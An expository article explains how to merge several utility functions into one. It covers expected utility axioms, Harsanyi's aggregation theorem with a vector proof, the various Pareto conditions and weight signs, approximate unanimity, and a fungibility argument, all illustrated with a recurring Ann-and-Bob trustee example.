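# How to merge several utility functions into one, and what sets the weights

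## What does a utility function say, and what does it leave out?

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. A person with that function prefers the option with the higher number or, when outcomes are uncertain, the higher average number. Each function describes one set of preferences, but a single decision often has to serve several sets, and then someone has to merge their functions into one. The obvious method is to add them up, though the result then depends on each function's units, which are arbitrary.

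Sometimes one decision-maker serves several people. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) has a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot attend, and he wants to know which of his friends would enjoy it most. Allocating donor hearts is a more serious case. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes one way to merge the views of the people with a stake in the policy. The method derives a utility function from each person's answers, scales all the functions to a common size, and averages them. The paper notes that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization", meaning a rule for setting the scales, and that a different rule is available.

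The several functions can also belong to one person, who still has to choose a single option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports the economist Amartya Sen's suggestion that each person has several rankings of the options: one for narrow self-interest, one that adds sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both.

A machine can also have a utility function. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning give it a numerical reward for each answer. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high expected reward, so the reward serves as a utility function. Developers usually want more than one thing from the answers. *ORPG* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, pairs helpfulness with harmlessness in one experiment and the correctness of mathematical answers with their length in another.

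### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is one way things may turn out. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. Most real choices are between lotteries: someone setting off on a long walk can take an umbrella and be dry but encumbered for certain, or leave it at home and be either wet or dry and free. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average utility of its outcomes, each counted in proportion to its probability:

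EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₖU(oₖ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the umbrella case with a 60% chance of rain. Suppose getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has 5, and staying dry without it has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is the better choice. The decision therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't include that spacing.

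In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the spacing between utilities can come from a person's preferences between lotteries. If those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the person does.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts, for example, that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty.

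Transitivity requires that if a person finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then she finds L at least as good as N. The usual defence is the money pump argument. Someone who prefers M to L, N to M and L to N will pay a little each time to swap what she has for the option she prefers, and after three swaps she holds what she started with and has less money.

Continuity requires that if she ranks lottery M between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good for her as M. However bad an outcome is, she must therefore accept a small enough chance of it in exchange for any gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a small chance of death, although people often balk at the idea of risking death for $10.

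Independence does most of the work in what follows. Suppose she prefers L to M. Then for any third lottery N, and any probability p above 0, she must also prefer

p chance of L, otherwise N

to

p chance of M, otherwise N.

Indifference has to carry over in the same way. To see why this is appealing, suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability p. On tails she gets N whatever she chose, so her choice matters only on heads, when she gets whichever of L and M she chose. N cannot improve or spoil L the way milk improves tea or spoils orange juice, because she never gets both.

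All the same, many people break the axiom in a case that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are these:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Option 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Option 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

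Many people prefer option 2 to option 1, and option 3 to option 4, because it would be painful to walk away with nothing when $2,400 was certain, whereas with options 3 and 4 the most likely result is nothing anyway. But options 1 and 2 have the same prize as each other in the last column, and so do options 3 and 4. Without that column, the choice between options 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between options 3 and 4. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is set at 0, preferring option 2 to option 1 requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500), and preferring option 3 to option 4 requires it to be smaller.

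Defenders of independence can build a money pump here too. Suppose someone prefers M to L, but prefers the coin toss that gives L on heads to the one that gives M. She pays a penny for the toss with L. If the coin lands heads, she pays another penny to swap L for M. She could have had M without paying anything by choosing the other toss. The argument assumes that she decides afresh once the coin has landed, and a defender of the Allais preferences may reject that assumption. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

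### Reading the numbers off choices

The proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also shows how to measure utility. The person's worst outcome is assigned utility 0 and her best is assigned 1. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is exactly as good for her as some lottery between the best and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery is the intermediate outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each outcome inside a more complicated lottery with its matching best-or-worst lottery doesn't change how good the whole is for her. These replacements reduce every lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

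In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If she had instead been indifferent when the chance of Cardiff was 1/10, Bangkok would have utility 1/10, hardly better than Amsterdam.

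Her preferences don't require the values 0 and 1. If Amsterdam is 7 and Cardiff is 10, Bangkok must be 9.25, since 1/4 × 7 + 3/4 × 10 = 9.25. The new function is 3U + 7, where U is the old one, and it expresses the same preferences between all lotteries. The probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so the expected value of 3U + 7 is always three times the expected value of U, plus 7. The lottery with the higher expected utility under U therefore also has the higher expected utility under 3U + 7.

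The same goes for any positive affine transformation, which multiplies a utility function by a positive number and adds a constant. No other change is sure to preserve the person's preferences over lotteries. Squaring the original numbers keeps the three cities in order, but Bangkok drops to 9/16 while the lottery stays at 3/4, so a person who was indifferent now appears to prefer the lottery. The preferences therefore determine the whole function once somebody has chosen a zero and a unit. Temperature scales work the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units but measure the same temperatures.

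Comparisons of differences in one person's utility survive the change of scale. By Harsanyi's test, the gain from moving from P to P′ is larger than the gain from moving from Q to Q′ exactly when the person prefers an even chance of P′ or Q to an even chance of Q′ or P. Her choice between the two gambles reveals which gain is larger, and it does not depend on anyone's units.

There is no such test for comparing two people's utilities. Suppose one policy would lead to an outcome with utility 10 for Ann, and another to an outcome with utility 45 for Bob. These numbers can't be compared, because multiplying Ann's function by 10 would turn her 10 into 100 without changing any of her preferences. Even identical functions would not help. Two people might both rank the three cities in the order above and both be indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. The range from Amsterdam to Cardiff could still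 run from terrible to wonderful for one of them, and from bad to somewhat less bad for the other.

Economists saw this difficulty well before they had the theorem. Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, begins by conceding that the naive view of social welfare, as a sum of utilities that anyone can measure and compare by intuition, had not survived criticism from Vilfredo Pareto's school. Harsanyi still considered comparisons between people meaningful, and thought that people make them all the time, with errors, from what they know of human psychology. But that knowledge is extra information that Ann's and Bob's utility functions do not contain.

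### Unanimity, and an example with four outcomes

A merged function should at least satisfy the unanimity principle, also known as the Pareto principle, which requires it to rank one lottery above another whenever every party does. A party is whoever or whatever an original function belongs to, whether a person, a value or an objective. The principle doesn't determine how to rank lotteries when the parties disagree. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on control systems that act for many people, gives the same condition for a society and its members.

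Let Ann have the utility function U1 and Bob the function U2, and let a trustee choose for them among four outcomes.

| Outcome | U1 (Ann) | U2 (Bob) | U1 + U2 | 100 × U1 + U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 6 | 45 | 51 | 645 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 6 | 600 |

The numbers in Ann's and Bob's columns summarise choices of the kind just described. Ann is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Bob is indifferent when those chances are 55% and 45%.

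D is dominated, because B is better for Bob and no worse for Ann. The unanimity principle as worded above does not apply to that pair, since Ann is indifferent between B and D, and precise versions of the principle differ on how to treat indifference. But a lottery with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of A has an expected utility of 6.4 for Ann and 40.5 for Bob, and both prefer it to D. So if the trustee can use lotteries, unanimity rules out D. It does not settle the choice among A, B and C, because Ann ranks them in that order and Bob ranks them in reverse.

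So the trustee tries adding the raw numbers, and C has the highest sum, at 100. If Ann restates her utilities in units a hundred times smaller, as one might restate metres in centimetres, her numbers become 1,000, 600, 0 and 600. Her preferences have not changed, but A now has the highest sum and C the lowest. If the new units are only ten times smaller than the original ones, B comes first with 105, against 100 each for A and C. Shifting Ann's zero by adding 7 to each of her numbers raises all four sums by 7 and leaves their order unchanged. This is why Harsanyi holds that a sum of utilities needs a common unit but no common zero.

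Multiplying Ann's numbers by 100 is the same as giving her a weight of 100. A trustee who adds the raw numbers is therefore using weights that depend on the arbitrary units of Ann's and Bob's utilities. The trustee can't avoid weights by combining the numbers some other way if the merged function must satisfy the four axioms and respect unanimity. Harsanyi proved that any such function is a weighted sum, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves it again.

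*Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the problem can arise with only one person. Someone knows that she ranks Z above Y and Y above X, but she is unsure by how much. She thinks it equally likely that the step from X to Z is twice the step from X to Y or ten times as large. She has to choose between Y for certain and a lottery with a 20% chance of Z and an 80% chance of X. Even though her uncertainty stays the same, her choice depends on which step she sets at 1 under both hypotheses. If she sets the step from X to Y at 1, the lottery has an average expected utility of 1.2 and Y has 1, so she should gamble. If she sets the step from X to Z at 1, the lottery has 0.2 and Y has 0.3, so she should choose Y.

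Researchers have measured this effect in machine learning. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains a language model on two rewards: a voting score between 0 and 1, and a measure of the model's certainty whose scale depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. The paper's method puts each reward on a standard scale before adding them. When the researchers instead added the raw rewards and standardised only the total, the certainty reward outweighed the voting score roughly tenfold in the training signal, and the model's accuracy fell.

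## Why must the merged function be a weighted sum?

The trustee who added Ann's and Bob's utilities got a ranking that changed with their units. Multiplying the utilities avoids this problem. If Ann restates her numbers in units a hundred times smaller, every product becomes a hundred times larger and the ranking stays the same. The product V = U1 × U2 is 6 × 45 = 270 for B and 0 for A, C and D.

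V ranks the four outcomes well. It puts the compromise, B, first, and it never reverses a preference that Ann and Bob share. But its ranking depends on where they set their zeros. If Ann adds 7 to each of her numbers, C scores 700 and B only 585. V has a more serious fault when the trustee has to choose between lotteries.

| Lottery | Ann | Bob | Expected value of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% C | 7 | 30 | 0 |
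| 10% B, 90% D | 6 | 4.5 | 27 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the lottery between A and C, but a trustee who maximises the expected value of V chooses the lottery between B and D. Any weighted sum with positive weights ranks the lottery between A and C higher, because switching to it raises Ann's expected utility by 1 and Bob's by 25.5, which adds w1 + 25.5w2 to the sum.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, shows that every merged function other than a weighted sum, not just a product, has the same fault on some pair of lotteries.

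### The theorem

The theorem has four premises:

- Each party's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so the functions U1, …, Un represent them.
- The merged preferences satisfy the same axioms, so a function U represents them.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities. If a lottery has a 30% chance of C, the trustee and every party agree that it does.
- If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged function is indifferent too. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

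If all four hold, there are numbers w1, …, wn and c such that, for every outcome,

U = w1U1 + w2U2 + … + wnUn + c

The constant c doesn't affect any choice, because it adds the same amount to every lottery. Pareto indifference still allows negative or zero weights, and making them positive requires a stronger condition. Conversely, any weighted sum satisfies Pareto indifference, because when every party is indifferent between two lotteries, each term of the sum has the same expected value in both, so the sum does too.

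The premises do not mention people. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) presents the result as applying to any collective of rational agents. Hänni is interested in it partly because of moral uncertainty, where the parties are the moral theories one person finds plausible.

### A proof for finitely many outcomes

We can write each utility function as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each outcome, and each lottery as a vector of probabilities. Ann's function is then (10, 6, 0, 6), and the lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C is (0.7, 0, 0.3, 0). To get the dot product of two vectors, we multiply their matching entries and add the results, so the expected utility of a lottery L under a utility function U is the dot product U·L. Two vectors are orthogonal if their dot product is 0. A vector is therefore orthogonal to the constant vector K = (1, 1, …,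 1) exactly when its entries add up to 0.

The proof first shows that any vector whose entries add up to zero is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. For example, the vector z = (−27, 40, −18, 5) has positive entries that add up to 45 and negative entries that add up to −45. Dividing the positive entries by 45 gives a lottery L with an 8/9 chance of B and a 1/9 chance of D. Dividing the negative entries by −45 gives a lottery M with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. So z = 45(L − M). The same method works for any other vector whose entries add up to zero, except the zero vector, which is the difference between a lottery and itself.

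Suppose some vector z is orthogonal to K and to every party's function. Because z is orthogonal to K, it is a multiple of L − M for some lotteries L and M. Because z is also orthogonal to each Ui, each party has the same expected utility from L as from M and is therefore indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference, the merged function U must also assign L and M the same expected utility, so U is orthogonal to z.

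The weighted sums of K and the parties' functions form a flat space through the origin, like a plane in a room. Dropping a perpendicular from U to this space gives U = S + R, where S lies in the space and R is orthogonal to everything in it. By the previous step, U is orthogonal to R, so U·R = 0. But U·R = S·R + R·R, and S·R = 0, so R·R = 0. Since R·R is the sum of the squares of R's entries, every entry must be 0. So U equals S, a weighted sum of the parties' functions plus a constant.

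For Ann and Bob, the vector z = (−27, 40, −18, 5) and its multiples are the only vectors orthogonal to K, U1 and U2. Pareto indifference therefore requires only that the lotteries L and M be equally good, since both give Ann 6 and Bob 40. The trustee can assign any values to A, C and D, and the requirement then determines the value of B. V violates this requirement because its expected value is 240 for L and 0 for M.

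The theorem also holds when there are infinitely many outcomes. In *A note on affine aggregation*, De Meyer and Mongin (1995) prove it for any set of options that meets one condition. For any two options and any mixture of their utilities, some option must give the parties and the merged function that mixture. Lotteries always meet this condition, because a lottery between the two options gives the mixture.

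### Where the addition comes from

The vector proof is short but doesn't explain why the utilities should be added rather than combined in some other way. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an argument that does. Its example also has two people called Ann and Bob, but here they are sharing fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least. Suppose the merged function assigns 0 to the outcome in which both get coconuts and 1 to the outcome in which both get bananas. The problem is to find the value it should assign to the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

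Compare two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has a reason to prefer one arrangement, so the merged function must give both arrangements the same expected value. Since the outcome with two coconuts is worth 0, giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth as much as giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, plus giving Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

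Each person's weight is the value the merged function places on giving them a banana instead of a coconut. Suppose Ann finds an apple exactly as good as an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent, so the merged function must value the two options equally, as Ann does. An apple for Ann is therefore worth 80% as much as a banana for her. If the banana adds 0.4, the apple adds 0.32. Similarly, if a banana for Bob adds 0.6, a strawberry that he puts halfway between a coconut and a banana adds 0.3. Giving Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry has a total value of 0.62.

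A product gives a different answer because it is higher when both people do well at once. It ranks the "together" arrangement above the "separately" one, even though each person's own chances are the same in both. The lottery between A and C in the trustee's problem is the "separately" kind, because it gives Ann a good chance of her best outcome and Bob a fair chance of his, but never both at once.

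### The gap in Harsanyi's proof

The fruit argument assumes that the trustee can change what Ann gets without affecting Bob. Harsanyi's original proof used a similar assumption without stating it. D'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, call this assumption Independent Prospects. It requires that, for each party, there be two lotteries such that the party prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them.

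Ann and Bob in the trustee example meet this condition because only Ann has a preference between A and D, and only Bob has one between B and D. Adding a third person, Carol, who cares about both of them and has the utility function U1 + U2, would break it. Carol is indifferent whenever Ann and Bob both are, so no pair of lotteries matters to her alone. Two business partners with the same preferences would also break the condition.

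According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, Zoltan Domotor in 1979 and Kim Border in 1981 showed that the theorem does not need Independent Prospects. The vector proof above doesn't use it either, because adding Carol's vector to a space that already contains it doesn't change the space. But without the condition, the weights may not be unique. For example, the merged function U1 + U2 can be written with a weight of 1 each for Ann and Bob and 0 for Carol, or with 1 for Carol and 0 for the others.

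Others have since proved the theorem in different ways, including Peter Fishburn in 1984, Peter Hammond in 1992 and John Weymark in 1993. De Meyer and Mongin's proof is among the most general. The theorem is therefore secure, and the remaining disputes are about its premises and meaning.

One such dispute concerns the weights. The theorem shows that a given merged function is a weighted sum of a given set of functions for the parties. If Ann had wanted something else, the weights might have been different. Amartya Sen objected that this is no foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being, because a utilitarian's weights don't vary with what people want.

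*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) gives a version of the theorem for rules that produce a merged ranking for every possible set of utility functions. Mongin requires each ranking to satisfy the axioms and Pareto indifference, and requires the ranking of any two lotteries to depend only on the utilities that the parties attach to those two. If the options vary at least a little, any such rule uses the same weights for every set of functions. This meets Sen's objection, but the ranking still depends on the parties' units, because the rule uses the utility numbers as given.

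### The signs of the weights

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. For example, the function −U1 gives two options equal value whenever Ann and Bob are both indifferent between them, so it satisfies all four premises, but it ranks Ann's best outcome last. D'Aspremont and Mongin list negative weights among the standard objections to the theorem as Harsanyi first stated it. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi had already suggested fixing this with a stronger condition in a footnote to the 1955 paper.

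A slightly stronger condition, called Pareto weak preference, rules out negative weights. If every party finds L at least as good as M, the merged function must assign L at least as high a value as M. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about vectors. Given vectors a1, …, ak and b, exactly one of two things is true. Either b is a sum of multiples of the a's in which no multiplier is negative, or some vector z has a dot product of at least 0 with every a and below 0 with b. Geometrically, the sums with no negative multipliers fill a cone that starts at the origin. If b lies outside the cone, a flat surface can separate the two, and z is perpendicular to that surface, pointing away from b.

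Let the a's be U1, …, Un together with K and −K, and let b be U. Including both K and −K allows the constant c to take either sign. If U were not a sum of the required kind, the lemma would give a vector z whose dot product is at least 0 with each of the a's but below 0 with U. Since the dot products with K and −K are both at least 0, the entries of z add up to zero, so z is a positive multiple of some difference L − M. Every party would then find L at least as good as M, but M would have the higher merged utility, which contradicts Pareto weak preference. Hence U is a weighted sum with no negative weights.

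De Meyer and Mongin apply the same result to a single person facing uncertainty. Suppose she is choosing between plans, each of which gives her one lottery if it rains and another if it stays dry. Rain and dry weather replace the parties, and the utility of a plan in each is the utility of the lottery she would get in that weather. If a plan that is at least as good in both kinds of weather is always at least as good overall, her overall utility is a weighted sum with no negative weights. Scaled to add up to 1, those weights are her probabilities for rain and dry weather. The mathematics is the same as for merging the utilities of several parties, but the weather case has the advantage that one person's utility scale applies in both kinds of weather.

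Pareto weak preference still allows a weight of zero. U1 alone satisfies it, even though it gives Bob's utility zero weight and ranks B and D equally, when B is worth 45 to Bob and D is worth nothing to him. Strict Pareto rules this out. It requires the merged function to rank L above M if every party finds L at least as good as M and at least one party prefers L. In the example, Ann prefers A to D and Bob is indifferent, so the merged function must rank A above D. The weighted sum for A exceeds that for D by 4w1, so w1 must be positive. The merged function must also rank B above D, and their weighted sums differ by 45w2, so w2 must be positive too.

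Parties like Carol, who are never the only ones with a preference between two lotteries, need a more general argument. Suppose that Strict Pareto and Pareto indifference both hold, but that no weighted sum equal to the merged function U gives Carol a positive weight and nobody a negative one. By Farkas' lemma, there would then be two lotteries L and M such that everyone finds L at least as good as M and Carol prefers L, but U is no higher for L than for M. Strict Pareto rules this out. The same argument applies to every party, so for each one there is a weighted sum equal to U in which that party's weight is positive and no weight is negative. Averaging these sums gives a weighted sum equal to U in which every party's weight is positive.

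The trustee's original unanimity principle instead required the merged function to rank L above M whenever every party prefers L to M. Economists call this Weak Pareto. It gives almost the same result, provided that the parties all agree on at least one preference, a condition De Meyer and Mongin call minimum agreement. Ann and Bob meet this condition because both prefer the lottery between A and C to the one between B and D.

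To see why one agreed preference is enough, suppose that everyone finds L at least as good as M, but the merged function prefers M. We can alter L by adding a tiny chance of replacing it with the lottery that all the parties prefer in the agreed pair, and alter M by adding the same chance of replacing it with the other lottery in the pair. Every party then strictly prefers the altered L. But if the chance is small enough, the merged function still prefers the altered M, which violates Weak Pareto. So Weak Pareto with minimum agreement implies Pareto weak preference, and no weight is negative. The weights cannot all be zero either, because the merged function would then be indifferent between the agreed pair, which also violates Weak Pareto. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on LessWrong, starts from Weak Pareto and minimum agreement too, with an artificial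 intelligence in the trustee's place.

| Condition | When it applies | What the merged function must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | every party is indifferent between L and M | be indifferent | any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | every party finds L at least as good as M | find L at least as good | none negative |
| Weak Pareto, with minimum agreement | every party prefers L | prefer L | none negative, at least one positive |
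| Strict Pareto, with minimum agreement | every party finds L at least as good, and at least one prefers it | prefer L | all positive |
| Strong Pareto | as for Pareto indifference and Strict Pareto together | satisfy both | all positive |

The last column describes weights that one can choose. When parties such as Carol make the weights ambiguous, the same function can also be written with other weights, which may have different signs.

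Without minimum agreement, a Pareto condition may never apply, and then it does not restrict the merged function. Weymark gives an example with three outcomes, in which one party cares only about making the first outcome likely and the other cares only about making it unlikely. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so neither Weak Pareto nor Strict Pareto ever applies. The merged function can therefore rank options by the probability of the third outcome alone, and such a function is not a weighted sum of the parties' functions. De Meyer and Mongin give another case, in which one party is indifferent between all options. Weak Pareto never applies there either, and the merged function can be the exact reverse of the other party's.

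### What each premise contributes

Merging utilities in any other way means giving up one of the premises. The most tempting one to drop is that the merged function follows expected utility, because many other formulas then respect unanimity. One of these is a second product rule, W, which multiplies the parties' expected utilities, whereas V multiplied their utilities for each outcome and then took the average. W gives the lottery between A and C a value of 7 × 30 = 210 and the lottery between B and D a value of 6 × 4.5 = 27, so it ranks the first lottery higher, as Ann and Bob do. As long as nobody's utility is below zero, any change that raises both expected utilities raises W.

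W breaks the independence axiom instead. W is 0 for both A and C, but 5 × 50 = 250 for a fair coin toss between them. By independence, if A and C are equally good, a toss between them is exactly as good as C. A trustee who follows W also has trouble keeping to a decision, because once the coin lands on A, W is back to 0 and the trustee would rather toss again. A rule that uses only the worse-off party's expected utility, after rescaling both functions to run from 0 to 1, also respects unanimity but breaks independence in the same way.

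Economists still use such rules. The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximises the product of what each side gains over having no agreement. This product is W when both sides get zero without an agreement. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that neither Nash's solution nor a well-known rival by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky can come from a merged preference that satisfies the axioms. It also cites work by Yves Sprumont, who dropped the requirement that the merged preference follow expected utility and arrived at an egalitarian rule. The main reason for rejecting this premise is that a trustee may think the coin toss is better than A or C because it is fair.

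If the parties don't satisfy the expected utility axioms, there may be no merged ranking that satisfies both those axioms and Strong Pareto. Suppose Ann is the only party and has the Allais preferences, which no utility function fits because they violate independence. By Strong Pareto, the merged ranking must be identical to hers, so it violates independence too.

The theorem requires shared probabilities because each party judges a lottery by the probabilities of its outcomes. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *The Oxford Handbook of Well-Being and Public Policy*, explain that the theorem holds for risk, where the probabilities are given, but does not extend to uncertainty, where the parties may have different beliefs.

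Pareto indifference excludes everything the parties don't care about. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk quote Harsanyi, who lists "the separate interests of a superindividual state" among the things it excludes. Suppose two lotteries are equally good for Ann and for Bob, but one involves breaking a promise that neither of them cares about. The trustee may think the promise matters anyway. Pareto indifference does not allow that, but the trustee can easily fix this by making promise-keeping a party with its own utility function. The theorem then applies to three parties, and promise-keeping gets a weight too.

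A harder objection to answer is that unanimity should count when outcomes are certain but not when people are choosing between lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk name several philosophers who have defended this position. One reason for it is that people sometimes agree on a lottery only because none of them knows yet who will lose. This view does not rule out V, because V respects every preference that Ann and Bob share about the four outcomes themselves. The drawback, as the table at the start shows, is that with V the trustee picks a lottery that leaves Bob with 0 nine times out of ten and never gives Ann more than 6. The lottery they both prefer gives either Ann 10 or Bob 100. That lottery is sure to leave one of them with 0, but the trustee's choice also does so nine times out of ten.

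### When unanimity holds only approximately

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that a merged function that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. This matters in practice because a real trustee might respect unanimity only most of the time, or only when a lot is at stake. Suppose that, whenever every party finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, the merged function puts M above L by at most some number ε. Then there is a weighted sum with no negative weights that differs from the merged function by at most ε/2 for every lottery. Conversely, any merged function within ε/2 of such a sum for every lottery violates unanimity by at most ε.

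Suppose the trustee adds the raw utilities but gives B one extra point for being a compromise, so the values of A, B, C and D become 10, 52, 100 and 6. The largest violation involves the two lotteries from the vector proof. The first gives an 8/9 chance of B and a 1/9 chance of D, and the second gives a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Ann and Bob are each indifferent between them, but the merged function scores the first 8/9 of a point higher. Some weighted sum is therefore within half that gap, 4/9 of a point, of the trustee's function for every lottery.

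V is a much worse offender. Its largest violation involves the same two lotteries and comes to 240, so the nearest weighted sum is 120 away:

| Outcome | V | 60 × U1 + 6 × U2 − 480 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 | −120 |
| B | 270 | 150 | 120 |
| C | 0 | 120 | −120 |
| D | 0 | −120 | 120 |

A function that gives every outcome 135, and so ignores Ann and Bob, is within 135 of V, and the best weighted sum is hardly closer.

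The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the merged function's range, from its worst lottery to its best, because multiplying that function by ten also multiplies ε by ten. The parties' own units make no difference, since adjusting the weights can offset any change in them. If ε is as large as the merged function's range, the condition excludes nothing. Nascimento also shows that guaranteeing positive weights requires a more demanding approximate version of Strong Pareto than the obvious one.

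Nascimento's result relaxes only the unanimity condition, and the merged function still satisfies the expected utility axioms exactly. The bound therefore does not apply to W, which fully respects unanimity but violates independence, one of those axioms.

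## Does avoiding waste already commit you to a weighted sum?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a trustee whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but many people's preferences don't. In the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan (2013) imagines someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. Any utility function she adopts will contradict at least one of these preferences, so she needs a reason to adopt one at all.

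Another argument for weighted sums offers such a reason. It assumes that each party has a utility function, but not that the chooser has one. The chooser only has to avoid waste, which means she never picks a plan when another available plan is better for some party and worse for none. If she can also randomise, any plan she picks maximises some weighted sum of the parties' functions. Nisan credits the result to Stuart Armstrong, who described it in a 2010 post about bargaining.

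### A line that touches the frontier

A policy is a plan for what to do in every possible situation. Each policy gives each party an expected utility, so we can plot it as a point, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The four outcomes are A at (10, 0), B at (6, 45), C at (0, 100) and D at (6, 0).

If the trustee can reach two points, he can also reach every point on the straight line between them by choosing at random between the two policies. This assumes that Ann and Bob care only about what the randomising leads to, not about the randomising itself. The set of attainable points is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. In the example, it is a four-sided figure with corners at A, B, C and D. The Pareto frontier is its upper right edge, which runs from C to B to A.

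For any point P on the frontier, the points that are better for both parties fill a quadrant above P and to its right, and the trustee can't reach any of them. The quadrant and the attainable set are both convex and don't overlap, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, a straight line separates them. P is in the attainable set and is also the corner of the quadrant, so the line goes through P. With three parties the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

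Along any straight line, some weighted sum c1U1 + c2U2 has a constant value k. We can choose the signs so that the sum is at most k throughout the attainable set and at least k throughout the quadrant. Neither weight can then be negative. If c1 were negative, for instance, moving far enough right in the quadrant would bring the sum below k. So P maximises a weighted sum with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.

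The converse is easier to prove. If every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the sum can't be wasteful, because a policy that was better for one party and worse for none would have a higher sum.

In the example, let Bob's weight be 1 and Ann's be w. The sums are 10w for A, 6w + 45 for B, 100 for C and 6w for D. B's sum equals C's when 6w = 55, and A's equals B's when 4w = 45.

| Ann's weight w | Highest sum |
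|---|---|
| below 55/6 (about 9.17) | C |
| exactly 55/6 | B, C and every lottery between them |
| between 55/6 and 11.25 | B |
| exactly 11.25 | A, B and every lottery between them |
| above 11.25 | A |

The two thresholds are the slopes of the frontier. Moving from C to B, Bob loses 55 and Ann gains 6, so he loses about 9.17 for each unit she gains. Moving from B to A, he loses 11.25 for each unit she gains. The weight w is the most that the trustee will take from Bob to give Ann one more unit. Nisan calls such a ratio of weights a price, and the word "fungibility" in the title refers to this exchange of one value for another.

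D never has the highest sum when the weights are positive. A trustee who would otherwise choose D can adopt any w above 55/6 and do better for one party without harming the other. With a lower w he would switch to C, and Ann's utility would drop from 6 to 0. So a wasteful chooser can always improve matters by adopting suitable weights, but not just any weights.

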